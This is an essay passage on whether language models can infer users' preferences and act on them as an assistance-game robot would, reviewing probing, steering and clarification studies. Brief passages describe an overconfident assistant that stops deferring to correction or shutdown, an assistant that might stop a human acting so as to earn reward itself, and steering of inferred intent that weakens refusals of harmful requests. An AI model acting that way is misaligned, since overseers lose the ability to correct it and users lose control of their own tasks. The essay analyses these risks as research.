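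A person who reaches for the coffee jar nine mornings in ten may prefer coffee and usually act on that preference, or may prefer tea and be so bad at getting it that they reach for the coffee jar just as often. Under both hypotheses, the probability of coffee each morning is 0.9, so even a year of observations leaves the odds between them unchanged. In general, behaviour depends on both a goal and how the agent pursues it. An agent that always does what best serves a goal behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always does what serves it worst.

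The hypothesis of the hapless tea drinker is silly because of what we know about people. The kitchen robot's designer had built in some of this knowledge by supplying the figures for how often coffee drinkers and tea drinkers reach for the jar. Armstrong calls such starting points *normative assumptions*.

Stuart Russell questioned whether the result matters in practice. In 1997 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he had been trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he had played chess against his young daughter, tried to lose so that she would enjoy it, and sometimes failed. An observer cannot distinguish the two cases from the moves alone. A person who knows about prize money, and about parents and children, can do so easily, but a machine needs a source for that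 understanding.

Armstrong suggests that language models have already absorbed people's normative assumptions, because they are trained on text in which people constantly write about why others do things. When he described Kasparov playing a match against a computer for a large prize, GPT-3 answered that Kasparov wanted to win. When he changed the opponent to Kasparov's daughter, it answered that Kasparov more likely wanted to encourage her.

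This is probably the best general argument for Premise 2, because it explains how a language model could get something that a method of inverse reinforcement learning has to be given. But it doesn't fully establish the premise. Armstrong added that the method works on descriptions of behaviour, so the model's words must mean what ours do, even in situations nobody has described. The model also seems to produce usable assumptions only after post-training. Somebody who repeated the test got similar answers from a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, but many different unhelpful ones from the original version. If post-training is necessary, the people who gave the feedback had some influence on which assumptions the model applies.

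A model learns from many writers how people usually explain behaviour, but this may not show what a particular person wants. It is enough to reject the hapless tea drinker but less useful for the daughter, because many people in her position want a parent to move in, many do not, and people in both groups ask for help with a reply.

### Looking for the user inside the model

Researchers have used *probes* to search for representations of the user. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's internal activations, as Andreas's classifier did with the imaginary encyclopedia's authors.

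Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They had no real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they used GPT-3.5 and the Llama model to generate 13,900 conversations in which a role-played user had an assigned attribute. To read an attribute, they added an unfinished sentence in the assistant's voice ("I think the age of this user is") and applied the probe to the activations at the last word. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for status.

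They also tested whether this information affects the model's replies. They trained a second set of probes on activations at the end of the user's last message, and used the probes' directions to steer the model's activations. For each attribute, the model answered 30 questions twice, steered in opposite directions, such as towards older adult and towards adolescent. GPT-4 correctly matched the replies to the steering directions for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute.

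In one case, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A traveller with little money may well want a cheap ticket but is unlikely to want false information about which flights exist, so adapting the reply to this type of user made it less useful to them.

High accuracy means little if the words of the conversation already reveal the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers on the same conversations without a language model, using only the frequencies of short sequences of words and letters. Their accuracy was 98% for age, 92% for gender, 97% for education and 96% for status. The accuracy of all four of Chen and colleagues' reading probes is within the statistical uncertainty of these figures, and that of all four steering probes is lower.

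The role-played users seem to have revealed their attributes in their own messages, since classifiers that saw only those messages did about as well. The classifiers also relied partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained them on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% on the three attributes with data from both models.

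Chen and colleagues suggested that their probes were picking up more than the wording, because accuracy rose in the later layers of the network. But a probe applied to a single word's activations can use only the information that earlier layers have carried to that word, so accuracy could have risen because the network had gathered information about telltale words there.

So the accuracy figures no longer count as evidence that the model represents its user. They don't count against it either, as Garg points out, because the wording was so informative that a probe had almost no room to do better. The steering results still hold, since word frequencies can't explain why changing the activations changes the reply. But steering doesn't show how accurately the model places real users along those directions. Garg's test also doesn't undermine probing in general. In distinguishing true statements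 from false ones, the wording-only classifiers fell to 49% when they moved from comparisons of numbers to translations, where the published probes reached 97%.

### What the model takes the user to be

Invented users may also be a poor guide to how a model represents real ones. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts to study how a model represents the user, whether or not that representation is accurate.

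They gave a model each conversation, followed by multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers, averaged over different wordings and orders of the options. The questions covered 13 attributes, from gender and income to the user's emotional state and whether their intent was benign or adversarial. The researchers then trained two small linear maps, $A$ and $B$. The first compresses the model's activations after the conversation, $h$, into a vector $v$ of 128 numbers. The second adds this vector to the activations $h'$ of a copy of the model, which sees the question about the user but not the conversation:

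$$v=Ah,\qquad \tilde h'=h'+Bv.$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the copy's answers match the original model's as closely as possible. Since the copy receives only $v$ from the conversation, $v$ has to contain what the original's answers depended on.

The researchers also edited $v$. In Llama 3.1 8B, this switched the model's answer about the user to one they had chosen in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for an equally large edit based on the raw activations and 13% for a random edit. However, the edits to $v$ also changed an average of 37% of the answers about other attributes.

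The model's inferences about the user also affected its refusals. When the researchers shifted only the inferred intent from adversarial towards benign, the model refused the same harmful requests less often, though it still refused most of them. Random changes and changes to the inferred gender had much weaker effects. This is better evidence than probe accuracy that some representation of the user affects what a model does.

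The study is weaker evidence for Premise 2. Across the three models, four of the attributes lay along almost the same direction: whether the user means well, trusts AI, tolerates its errors and is friendly rather than hostile. Their average *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.91. A user who is sceptical of AI for good reasons would therefore look much like one who means harm. The vectors for different users were also close to a common average, which the probes classified as a benign, middle-income European man, though with high confidence only for "benign". The part of each vector that distinguished one user from another was small, but it may still be the part that matters. The activations may also contain preferences that the researchers did not look for, since they chose the 13 attributes.

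The method also cannot show that the model's inferences about users are correct. If a model classified every nurse as a woman, a vector that reproduced this mistake would get a perfect score.

Holmov and colleagues found another reason to distrust experiments with artificial users. They trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on further prompts of this kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on what the models inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on those inferences.

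### A wish that the model represents but does not act on

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for what people want when they share something they have made, which is closer to a wish than user types such as age and income are. Each test message ended in identical words, such as an announcement that a birdhouse was finished and working. The sentence before it showed whether the sender wanted recognition ("I'm proud of this one") or blunt criticism.

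The study used 60 objects and eight differently worded versions of each intent. The probe trained on seven of the wordings and had to classify messages in the eighth. A classifier that used only word frequencies got 48% right, which is no better than guessing, so the study avoided the problem that Garg later found in the older probes. The activation probe reached 100% in all six models, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Kwon also tested two of the models before post-training, and the probe reached 99% in both. That fits the idea that a model learns to infer intentions because they help it predict text.

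The senders in these messages more or less said what they wanted. In a harder version, the context only implied it. For example, the object was a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests the sender wants appreciation, or part of a portfolio, which suggests the sender wants scrutiny. The probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% when using word frequencies.

But the replies often failed to use this information. When the sender wanted recognition, three of the six models gave it without unrequested feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. Pushing the activations towards "recognition" in the three weaker models raised the figure to between 85% and 98%. For the smallest Qwen model, an explicit instruction about the sender's intent worked nearly as well, raising the figure from 65% to 93%, but a vague instruction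 to consider what the person was looking for lowered it from 65% to 45%.

This is the most encouraging of the probing results for Premise 2, because the model had inferred something the sender wanted from this exchange. However, there were only two possibilities, and Kwon had decided in advance which was correct for each message. With another pair of implied wishes, being heard or getting a solution, the probe's accuracy was 71% to 86% and steering worked no better than steering in random directions. In both Qwen models that had given too much feedback, steering towards recognition also suppressed most of the criticism that senders had explicitly asked for, so its effect was not limited to senders who wanted recognition.

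### Learning one person's preferences

In an assistance game, the robot should get better at serving a person as it sees more of that person's choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then learns which flight the user chose.

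The users are simulated. For each of the four features, a user strongly or weakly prefers high values, strongly or weakly prefers low values, or has no preference. There are 624 possible users. After every round, the researchers measured how often the model picked the user's favourite in 100 new sets of three flights.

There are only 624 possible users, so a program called the Bayesian Assistant can carry out the ideal inference exactly. It starts by treating them all as equally likely, and each choice the user makes rules out those who would have chosen differently. The program recommends the flight that the largest number of the remaining users would choose, without settling on a single guess about the user.

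| | Accuracy after one choice | Accuracy after five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight language models, needed five choices to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian Assistant had after one. Most of the others barely improved. An earlier workshop paper, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (Qiu, 2024), reported flat performance for the Gemma 2 family. People who did the task with 48 of the simulated users weren't very good at it either, but they improved more than most of the models.

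The models did not do meaningfully better when they were asked to reason step by step, when the flights were described in plain numbers, or when the interaction was extended to 30 rounds. Models that had only been pretrained did no better either, so post-training is unlikely to be what prevented the others from learning.

### Teaching a model to update

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further on records of an assistant interacting with users. In one version, the recorded assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

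Models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which were sometimes wrong, than from the correct answers. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B reached 76% when trained on the guesses and 61% when trained on the correct answers. The figures were 75% and 62% for Llama 3 8B, and 68% and 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qiu and colleagues had expected that imitating the Bayesian Assistant's best guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and update. A likely reason for the difference is that the Bayesian Assistant's answer always depends on the choices so far, while the correct answer in the first round depends on preferences that the prompt doesn't yet reveal.

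The skill also carried over to flights with up to eight features, to hotels and to an online shop with real products, where it would be hard to write an exact Bayesian program. In the shop, the models were still less accurate than models trained directly on shopping data.

These results undermine the idea that pretraining automatically produces the kind of inference Premise 2 needs, but they show that a fairly ordinary kind of training can produce much of it. The researchers produced it using an explicit model of what a user might want, which they could discard after training. This supports the substitution claim in so far as the finished assistant no longer needs the explicit model. But someone had to build that model first, and it described one user at a time.

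All eight language models are now several generations old. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or ones trained to reason at length before answering, would also benefit from this training.

### When real people choose the flights

The simulated users have every combination of preferences equally often and always choose according to their preferences. To see what happens without these simplifications, the researchers asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose a flight from each of five sets.

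The original language models now did well after a single choice but still didn't improve with more choices. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that people's preferences are fairly predictable, so a model can do well by guessing what most people want. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary of the work, gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

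If 80% of travellers want the cheapest flight, an assistant that always recommends it is right 80% of the time without learning anything about any of them. The other 20% get the wrong recommendation every time, however often they choose something else. Average user satisfaction and average accuracy on real users would still look good. Testing Premise 2 requires checking whether the recommendations for those 20% improve as the evidence comes in.

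Every assistant, including the Bayesian Assistant, was less accurate with real people than with simulated ones, mainly because people's choices did not always fit their stated preferences. Armstrong's argument applies here. The Bayesian Assistant could infer preferences from choices because its designers had assumed that users choose what they prefer. When someone chose carelessly, the assistant ruled out their true preferences. The language models that had learned from it were more accurate with real users than it was, apparently because they tolerate such noise better. This gives some support to Armstrong's suggestion that language models can make up for assumptions that a formal method lacks, although nobody has shown that they do so by recognising careless choices.

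When what users say conflicts with what they choose, it also isn't obvious which reflects what they want. If a traveller says price matters most and then pays extra to leave at nine, either the statement or the choice could be the mistake.

### Preferences that change

The flight task lasts five rounds, and its users' preferences never change. A personal assistant may talk to the same person for months. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can track a user's preferences as they change. In its leading example, a user prefers Socratic discussion. Later she mentions that she has become a chief executive, and from then on she prefers direct frameworks, though she doesn't tell the assistant that her preference has changed. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant should no longer answer in the Socratic style.

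Real conversations don't record when or why somebody's preferences changed, so Li and colleagues generated the conversations from a known sequence of preferences. The test has 4,245 questions and 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation (about 163,000 tokens). Each question offers five replies that fit different preferences. Where a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

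To make the changes realistic, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated preferences connected with a planned event, such as a new experience they were looking forward to, before and after it. In 17.5% of cases where the event had happened or was under way, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues gave each simulated life event a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences.

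Of the 25 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, answering 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. If a model chose each of the four wrong replies equally often, the reply based on the outdated preference would account for 25% of its errors. It accounted for more than that in all 25 models, and significantly more in 23. All 25 were also less accurate about preferences that had changed than about those that had not.

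The scores below chance look worse than they are. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five different models had all answered wrongly in separate runs without the conversation history. The right reply to such questions is usually not the one that seems most natural for an average user, so a model that ignored the history and went by what most people want would do worse than random guessing. This selection makes sense for testing whether models infer an individual's preferences, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often an assistant misjudges people in ordinary use.

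The models were much worse at working out a new preference from what had happened to the user than at using one that somebody had spelled out, and forgetting does not seem to be the main reason. When Li and colleagues gave two of the newest models only the relevant conversations instead of the full history, accuracy did not rise. Systems that search the history for relevant passages didn't help either, because the conversation about the life event never names the new preference. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the two models' accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

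How far this counts as a failure of inference depends on how much the event reveals about the new preference. Someone who becomes a chief executive might well want more Socratic discussion, because fewer people will argue with them. Suppose an event changes a given preference with probability 0.175, and the new preference is equally likely to be any of four others. Before considering the details of the event, the old preference has a probability of 0.825 and each new one about 0.04. An ideal reasoner would switch only if the details fit one of the new preferences about 19 times better than the old one. In real life, then, an assistant that stuck to the old preference would often be making the best available guess. In HorizonBench, the connection should be easier to see than usual, because a language model wrote the event and the new preference together. Some histories also contain later remarks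 that express the new preference.

Even so, a reasoner that gave the old preference an 82% probability would know that it could be out of date, and could check with the user before relying on it. The multiple-choice format doesn't allow checking. Every change in the test also comes from an event in the user's life, which leaves out changes caused by the assistant's own replies.

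## From a belief about the user to an action

The third premise of the substitution claim is that acting on the inference serves the user the way the robot in an assistance game would. To test this premise separately from the first two, we can assume that the assistant's probabilities are exactly those the conversation supports.

A woman has a restaurant table and a hotel room booked for Friday, and she writes to her assistant, "Please cancel Friday". Given everything in the prompt, she means the restaurant with probability 0.6 and the hotel with probability 0.4. Cancelling the right booking is worth 10 to her. Cancelling the wrong one is worth −20, because she may not get it back. Answering a question takes a little of her time, so asking first and then cancelling the right booking is worth 9.

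The robot in an assistance game takes the action with the highest expected reward. Cancelling the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and cancelling the hotel 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8, so the robot asks. A text predictor instead gives each reply with the probability it assigns to that reply coming next. If it learned from the correspondence of secretaries who knew their employers' plans and never had to ask, it will cancel the restaurant 60% of the time and the hotel 40%, for an expected reward of 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × (−8) = −4.4. This perfectly forecasts what a secretary would do, but the woman would be better off without an assistant. Developers can also set a model to always give the most likely reply, but that only raises the expected reward to −2.

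The result depends on the secretaries. If they had been as unsure as the assistant, and had asked whenever it made sense to, a predictor of their replies would ask too. This is the best case for Premise 3, because the predictor reproduces their good decisions without calculating any rewards. However, those decisions suit what the secretaries knew and how serious their mistakes would be, and the assistant's situation may be different.

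We could instead prompt the predictor for the reply of a helper whose conversation turned out well, but this can fail. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a small card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart on each of three turns. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses, so the best first card is a diamond. If the predictor learned from players who choose at random, though, it saw those who started with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they had to pick two more diamonds by chance. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. When prompted to play like a winner, the predictor also starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would have completed the diamond sequence without a mistake.

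Similarly, a clarifying question helps only if the helper uses the answer well. If helpers in the training text often asked and then ignored the answer, a predictor of successful helpers would ask less often than it should.

### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer improves the decision that follows it. For a question with possible answers $y$ and actions $a$, it is

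$$\text{VoI}=\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid y]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)].$$

Without an answer, the assistant's best option is to leave both bookings alone, which is worth 0. With an answer, it earns 10, so the information is worth 10. Asking the question subtracts 1.

Information can have zero value but never negative value, because the assistant can always ignore it. For example, if the assistant asks whether the woman likes Italian food, her answer could move the probability of the restaurant to 0.65 or 0.55. Leaving both bookings alone is the best option in either case, so the assistant learns something about her that doesn't help it decide.

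How sure the assistant must be to act without asking depends on the stakes. Here the threshold is a probability of about 0.97. If the penalty for a wrong cancellation were only 1, the threshold would be about 0.91. The threshold comes from the rewards, so a posterior over what the user wants isn't enough to determine it.

Many requests to a chat assistant carry much less risk. Suppose the woman wants an email drafted, and having to correct a wrong guess reduces its value to her from 10 to 8. Writing the more likely version first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than asking. Sampling is worth 9.04. When a wrong guess loses so little value, the predictor does almost as well as the ideal robot, which may help explain why assistants that seldom ask are still useful.

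Uncertainty also gives an assistant a reason to let its principal overrule it. Suppose the assistant proposes cancelling the restaurant, and the woman stops it if that is the wrong booking. Proposing this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, while cancelling without asking is worth −2. The same reasoning applies to letting a principal switch the assistant off.

This reason to defer disappears as the assistant becomes more confident. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the restaurant, going ahead is worth 9.7, while waiting for the woman's approval is worth only about 9.4 if she makes the wrong decision one time in twenty. So uncertainty makes an assistant defer only if its confidence is justified. The predictor on the baking forum became more than 99% confident that a food chemist who had never baked was an expert baker, and an assistant with that belief would stop deferring when it most needed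 correction.

### Requests that leave things out

A principal who knows that the assistant is learning from her may choose her words or actions to teach it. The human in the office-supplies example did this by making one item of each kind. In that case, the assistant should interpret a message partly by asking why she chose it.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that does this. It assumes the human has a plan for both of them but mentions only part of it. For every possible goal, the assistant works out a plan, then calculates how likely a person with that plan would be to act and speak as the human did. A language model supplies the probability of the wording. In one test, the human puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant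 has to infer that she wants three of each.

The other tests took place in a grid of locked doors and coloured keys, where the human wanted one of four gems. The assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the human's words and 0.31 when it used only her actions. People who saw the same scenes gave it 0.67. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gave it 0.29, though it is now an old model and the puzzles also required spatial planning.

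The assistant also found actions that suited several goals at once. When the human asked it to unlock a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both gems she might want. An assistant that sampled one goal and pursued only that goal would have no reason to prefer this door.

But the assistant never gathered information, because its method for choosing actions assumes that its uncertainty will be gone after the next step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left question-asking to future work.

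### Learning to act on a belief

Laidlaw and colleagues' work on a house-building assistant shows how hard it can be to learn good actions, even in a game with a clear reward. They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a network towards actions that earned more reward. Various versions of it produced assistants that built between 0% and 7% of the house. The researchers attribute this to the reward being a noisy measure of the assistant's own choices, because it also depended on what the human did. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking a block was usually a mistake, so the assistants learned to do very little.

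The paper's method, AssistanceZero, trains one network with separate outputs that predict the hidden house plan, predict the human's next action, propose an action for the assistant and estimate future reward. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate what might follow from different actions. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house. It also learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest.

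The trained network did just as well without the search, taking actions directly from its own proposals. This result is encouraging for the substitution claim because it means an assistant may not need to calculate expected rewards while helping someone, provided its training has already taught it which actions lead to good outcomes.

The training also required a realistic simulated human. Simulated humans that followed the house plan as efficiently as possible completed at least 99% of it in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real players, and predicted real players' actions poorly. The best of those that only imitated recordings predicted actions well but completed just 41%. Combining imitation with planning raised this to 75%. In the version proposed for chat, a language model would simulate the human.

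One of the failed PPO assistants received reward only for its own actions, which made learning a little easier. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from acting so that it can do the work itself. The shared reward in an assistance game removes that incentive.

### A conversational assistance game

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to chat. In its *conversational assistance game*, the actions include messages, and the hidden $\theta$ is an ordinary-language description of the user's intent. The reward is the quality of the final result minus a penalty for the effort that messages require from the user.

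Solving this game exactly is not feasible, so their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to approximate each part of the calculation. The model proposes a handful of possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation. To evaluate a question, the model plays a user with one of these intents and answers it, and the system then updates its scores and estimates how good its next action would be. Averaged over the possible answers, the value of asking is

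$$V^{\text{ask}}=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(s',b')\big]-C(\text{question})-C(\text{answer}),$$

where $s'$ and $b'$ are the conversation and the belief after the answer, $V^{\text{act}}$ is the value of acting, and $C$ is the cost of a message. The system asks if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is greater than the value of acting now, and otherwise acts.

In one test, a household assistant prepared meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. An assistant that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% of the preferences. REVOIR, using the same language model without extra training, satisfied about 50%. With example users in the prompt, it satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of new users' preferences, while asking about a fifth as many questions as the trained assistant. An assistant that always asked did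 about 6 points worse than REVOIR with examples, so asking more questions isn't enough.

A second test used ambiguous factual questions. REVOIR's answers were more accurate than those of the same models prompted to reason and then either ask or answer. A variant that chose questions to reduce its uncertainty, whether or not the answer would improve the result, was about as accurate. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, that variant and a similar method needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods in that comparison needed more than before. REVOIR's result agrees with the email example, where guessing first was slightly better than asking.

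GPT-5.4-mini also asked very few clarifying questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let it reason for longer before replying, and the extra reasoning improved its accuracy only to a limited extent and unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to work on the answer without considering whether a question would help.

These results suggest that a good inference about the user doesn't automatically lead to good action. The language model that proposed the intents and played the user in REVOIR also sought too little clarification when prompted in the ordinary way. It could evidently supply the information needed for better decisions but didn't use it without the extra procedure. Kwon similarly found models that represented a sender's wish for recognition but still offered criticism.

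But language models played all the users and judged the answers. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the judge on an answer's quality in 41 of 57. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it would miss a question that is useful only together with another.

An explicit list of intents may also omit the right one. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, address this by adding a hypothesis that the user has no particular goal. A language model estimates how likely the user's words would be under each listed goal and under the no-goal hypothesis. If "I'd like something refreshing" is more likely from a person with no particular goal than from one who wants cocoa or noodles, the system proposes new goals. This would help with the food chemist, because the system can detect that every available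 explanation fits badly.

### Whether post-training can teach an assistant to ask

A defender of Premise 3 can reply that people don't use pure predictors as assistants. If asking leads to better results and post-training rewards those results, the model should learn to ask.

Part of the support for this reply is a proof by Douglas and colleagues that if a model repeatedly trains on its own successful games, its play approaches the best possible. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond is one third at first. After one round of training, the model always completes the sequence when it starts with a diamond, so that opening wins every time, while a heart still wins half the time. Training on the new winners raises the probability of starting with a diamond to one half, the next round to two thirds, and the one after that to four fifths. In an experiment with noughts and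 crosses, two rounds of this training raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent.

*CLAM* reported that the language models of its time rarely asked about ambiguous questions and gave wrong answers instead, but that prompting could get them to detect an ambiguity and ask about it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022), in *Assistance with Large Language Models*, trained GPT-3 on examples to answer clear questions directly and ask about vague ones. It answered more accurately than a version that could not ask. So a language model can learn to ask by imitating examples, without explicitly calculating what the question is worth.

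Post-trained assistants also respond to uncertainty by hedging instead of asking. *Overcoming RLHF* (2024) describes chatbots that answer vague requests with long replies covering several possibilities, when a question about the user's situation would have avoided the problem. If someone asks how to store bread, a reply that covers both the freezer and the bread bin may be more useful than a question. But hedging doesn't help with the Friday bookings, because covering both possibilities would mean cancelling both.

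What the assistant learns depends on what earns the reward. Suppose 100 annotators judge replies to "Please cancel Friday", and 60 of them approve of cancelling the restaurant because they assume that's what it means. None of the annotators will lose a hotel room if that is the wrong booking, so the ratings reflect how bad a mistake would be only if the annotators imagine it. A clarifying question may earn less approval because it doesn't yet accomplish anything. Laidlaw and colleagues see this as a weakness of scoring one reply at a time.

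Premise 3 therefore fails for a pure predictor, except where the people it predicts made good decisions with no more information than it has. The premise may be true for a post-trained assistant if the training rewards what matters to the user. But getting the reward right is a separate task from inferring what the user is like, and it is the task that an assistance game specifies.

### The prize and the frog

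Even an assistant that chooses well faces another problem, because each of its replies becomes part of the text it uses to infer the user. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example about two boxes to explain how this can go wrong.

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns to predict the expert but isn't given the expert's information. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that the opened box always contains the prize.

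Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random, say box 1. The opened box always contained the prize in its training data, so the model assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the true probability is one half.

Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the model opens. If the model treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

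$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{P(a=1\mid\theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a=1\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}=\frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12}=1.$$

But the model's choice did not depend on where the prize was, so it carries no information about that. Ortega and colleagues write the choice as $do(a)$, a notation for an *intervention*, which is an action that comes from outside the process the model learned about. This gives

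$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=P(\theta=1)=\tfrac12.$$

The model may still learn from what it finds. If $o$ is the content of the opened box, the two posteriors are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

They differ only in the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have taken this action.

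### An assistant that confirms its own guess

Suppose the regulars on the baking forum recognise many posters and adapt their replies to them. They give step-by-step explanations to 90% of novices and 20% of experts, so such an explanation is good evidence that the poster is a novice. An assistant that learned from the forum receives a message that doesn't indicate the user's skill. Since 70% of posters are novices, it guesses "novice" and writes a step-by-step explanation. If it then treats its own explanation as evidence, as it would a regular's, the probability of a novice rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or about 0.91, even though the user has provided no new information. A second explanation raises it to 0.98 in the same way.

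Now suppose that after the first explanation, the user replies with a technical phrase, which experts use five times as often as novices.

| | Probability of "novice" if the assistant's reply counts as evidence | If it counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After the explanation | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| After the user's technical phrase | 0.68 | 0.32 |

An assistant that counts its own reply as evidence about the user will probably go on writing for a novice, even though the phrase should have changed its belief.

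Ortega and colleagues showed how persistent such mistakes can be by simulating a choice between five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model imitates an imperfect expert, who picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run where the model treated its own choices as evidence, it played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times.

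When the model counts its own choice as evidence, each play of a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss divides those odds by only three, so a losing round still doubles them. When the model treated its choices as interventions, a loss divided the odds by three and a win tripled them, and in all three runs the model ended up mostly playing the best machine.

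Three runs are only an illustration, but a more general result supports the correction. When its choices are treated as interventions, the model is doing *Thompson sampling*, which means it draws one possibility from the posterior, acts as if it were true and learns from the outcome. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges on the expert's. So sampling can be a reasonable way to choose when a user can reject a draft, because the user loses little and shows the assistant what to change. With the Friday bookings, one wrong draw does lasting damage.

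Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built this correction into their assistant for the doors and keys. Without it, an assistant that has not yet moved may take its own inactivity as evidence that the human has a goal she needs no help with, which gives it even less reason to move. An outside observer, by contrast, should count both players' actions as evidence, provided that both are following the same plan. So a language model that is good at reading transcripts could still wrongly treat its own behaviour as evidence about the user when it takes part in the conversation.

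### When the error vanishes

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ has no effect if it is the same for every $\theta$. This happens when the helpers in the training text knew nothing about the user beyond what is in the prompt, because their replies then cannot depend on anything hidden. The factor also stops mattering if the user reveals $\theta$, for example by writing "I've never baked before". If the user's messages provide enough evidence about $\theta$, they will outweigh the assistant's false evidence. Ortega and colleagues accept that in many domains the error may be negligible for this reason.

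It should be worst where the user reveals little and the people in the training text knew a lot, as with the daughter who asked for help replying to her father. A friend answering her would probably know whether she dreads him moving in. A model that learned from such friends might draft a warm invitation based only on a guess, then treat the invitation as a sign that she wants him to come.

Prompts to chat models label each turn as the user's or the assistant's, so a model could in principle learn that the assistant's turns provide no evidence about the user. But the labels are not enough on their own, because in a transcript of a human helper who knew the user, the helper's turns do provide evidence about the user, labelled or not. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model has to learn to treat the same words as an observation when the user writes them and as an intervention when the model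 does.

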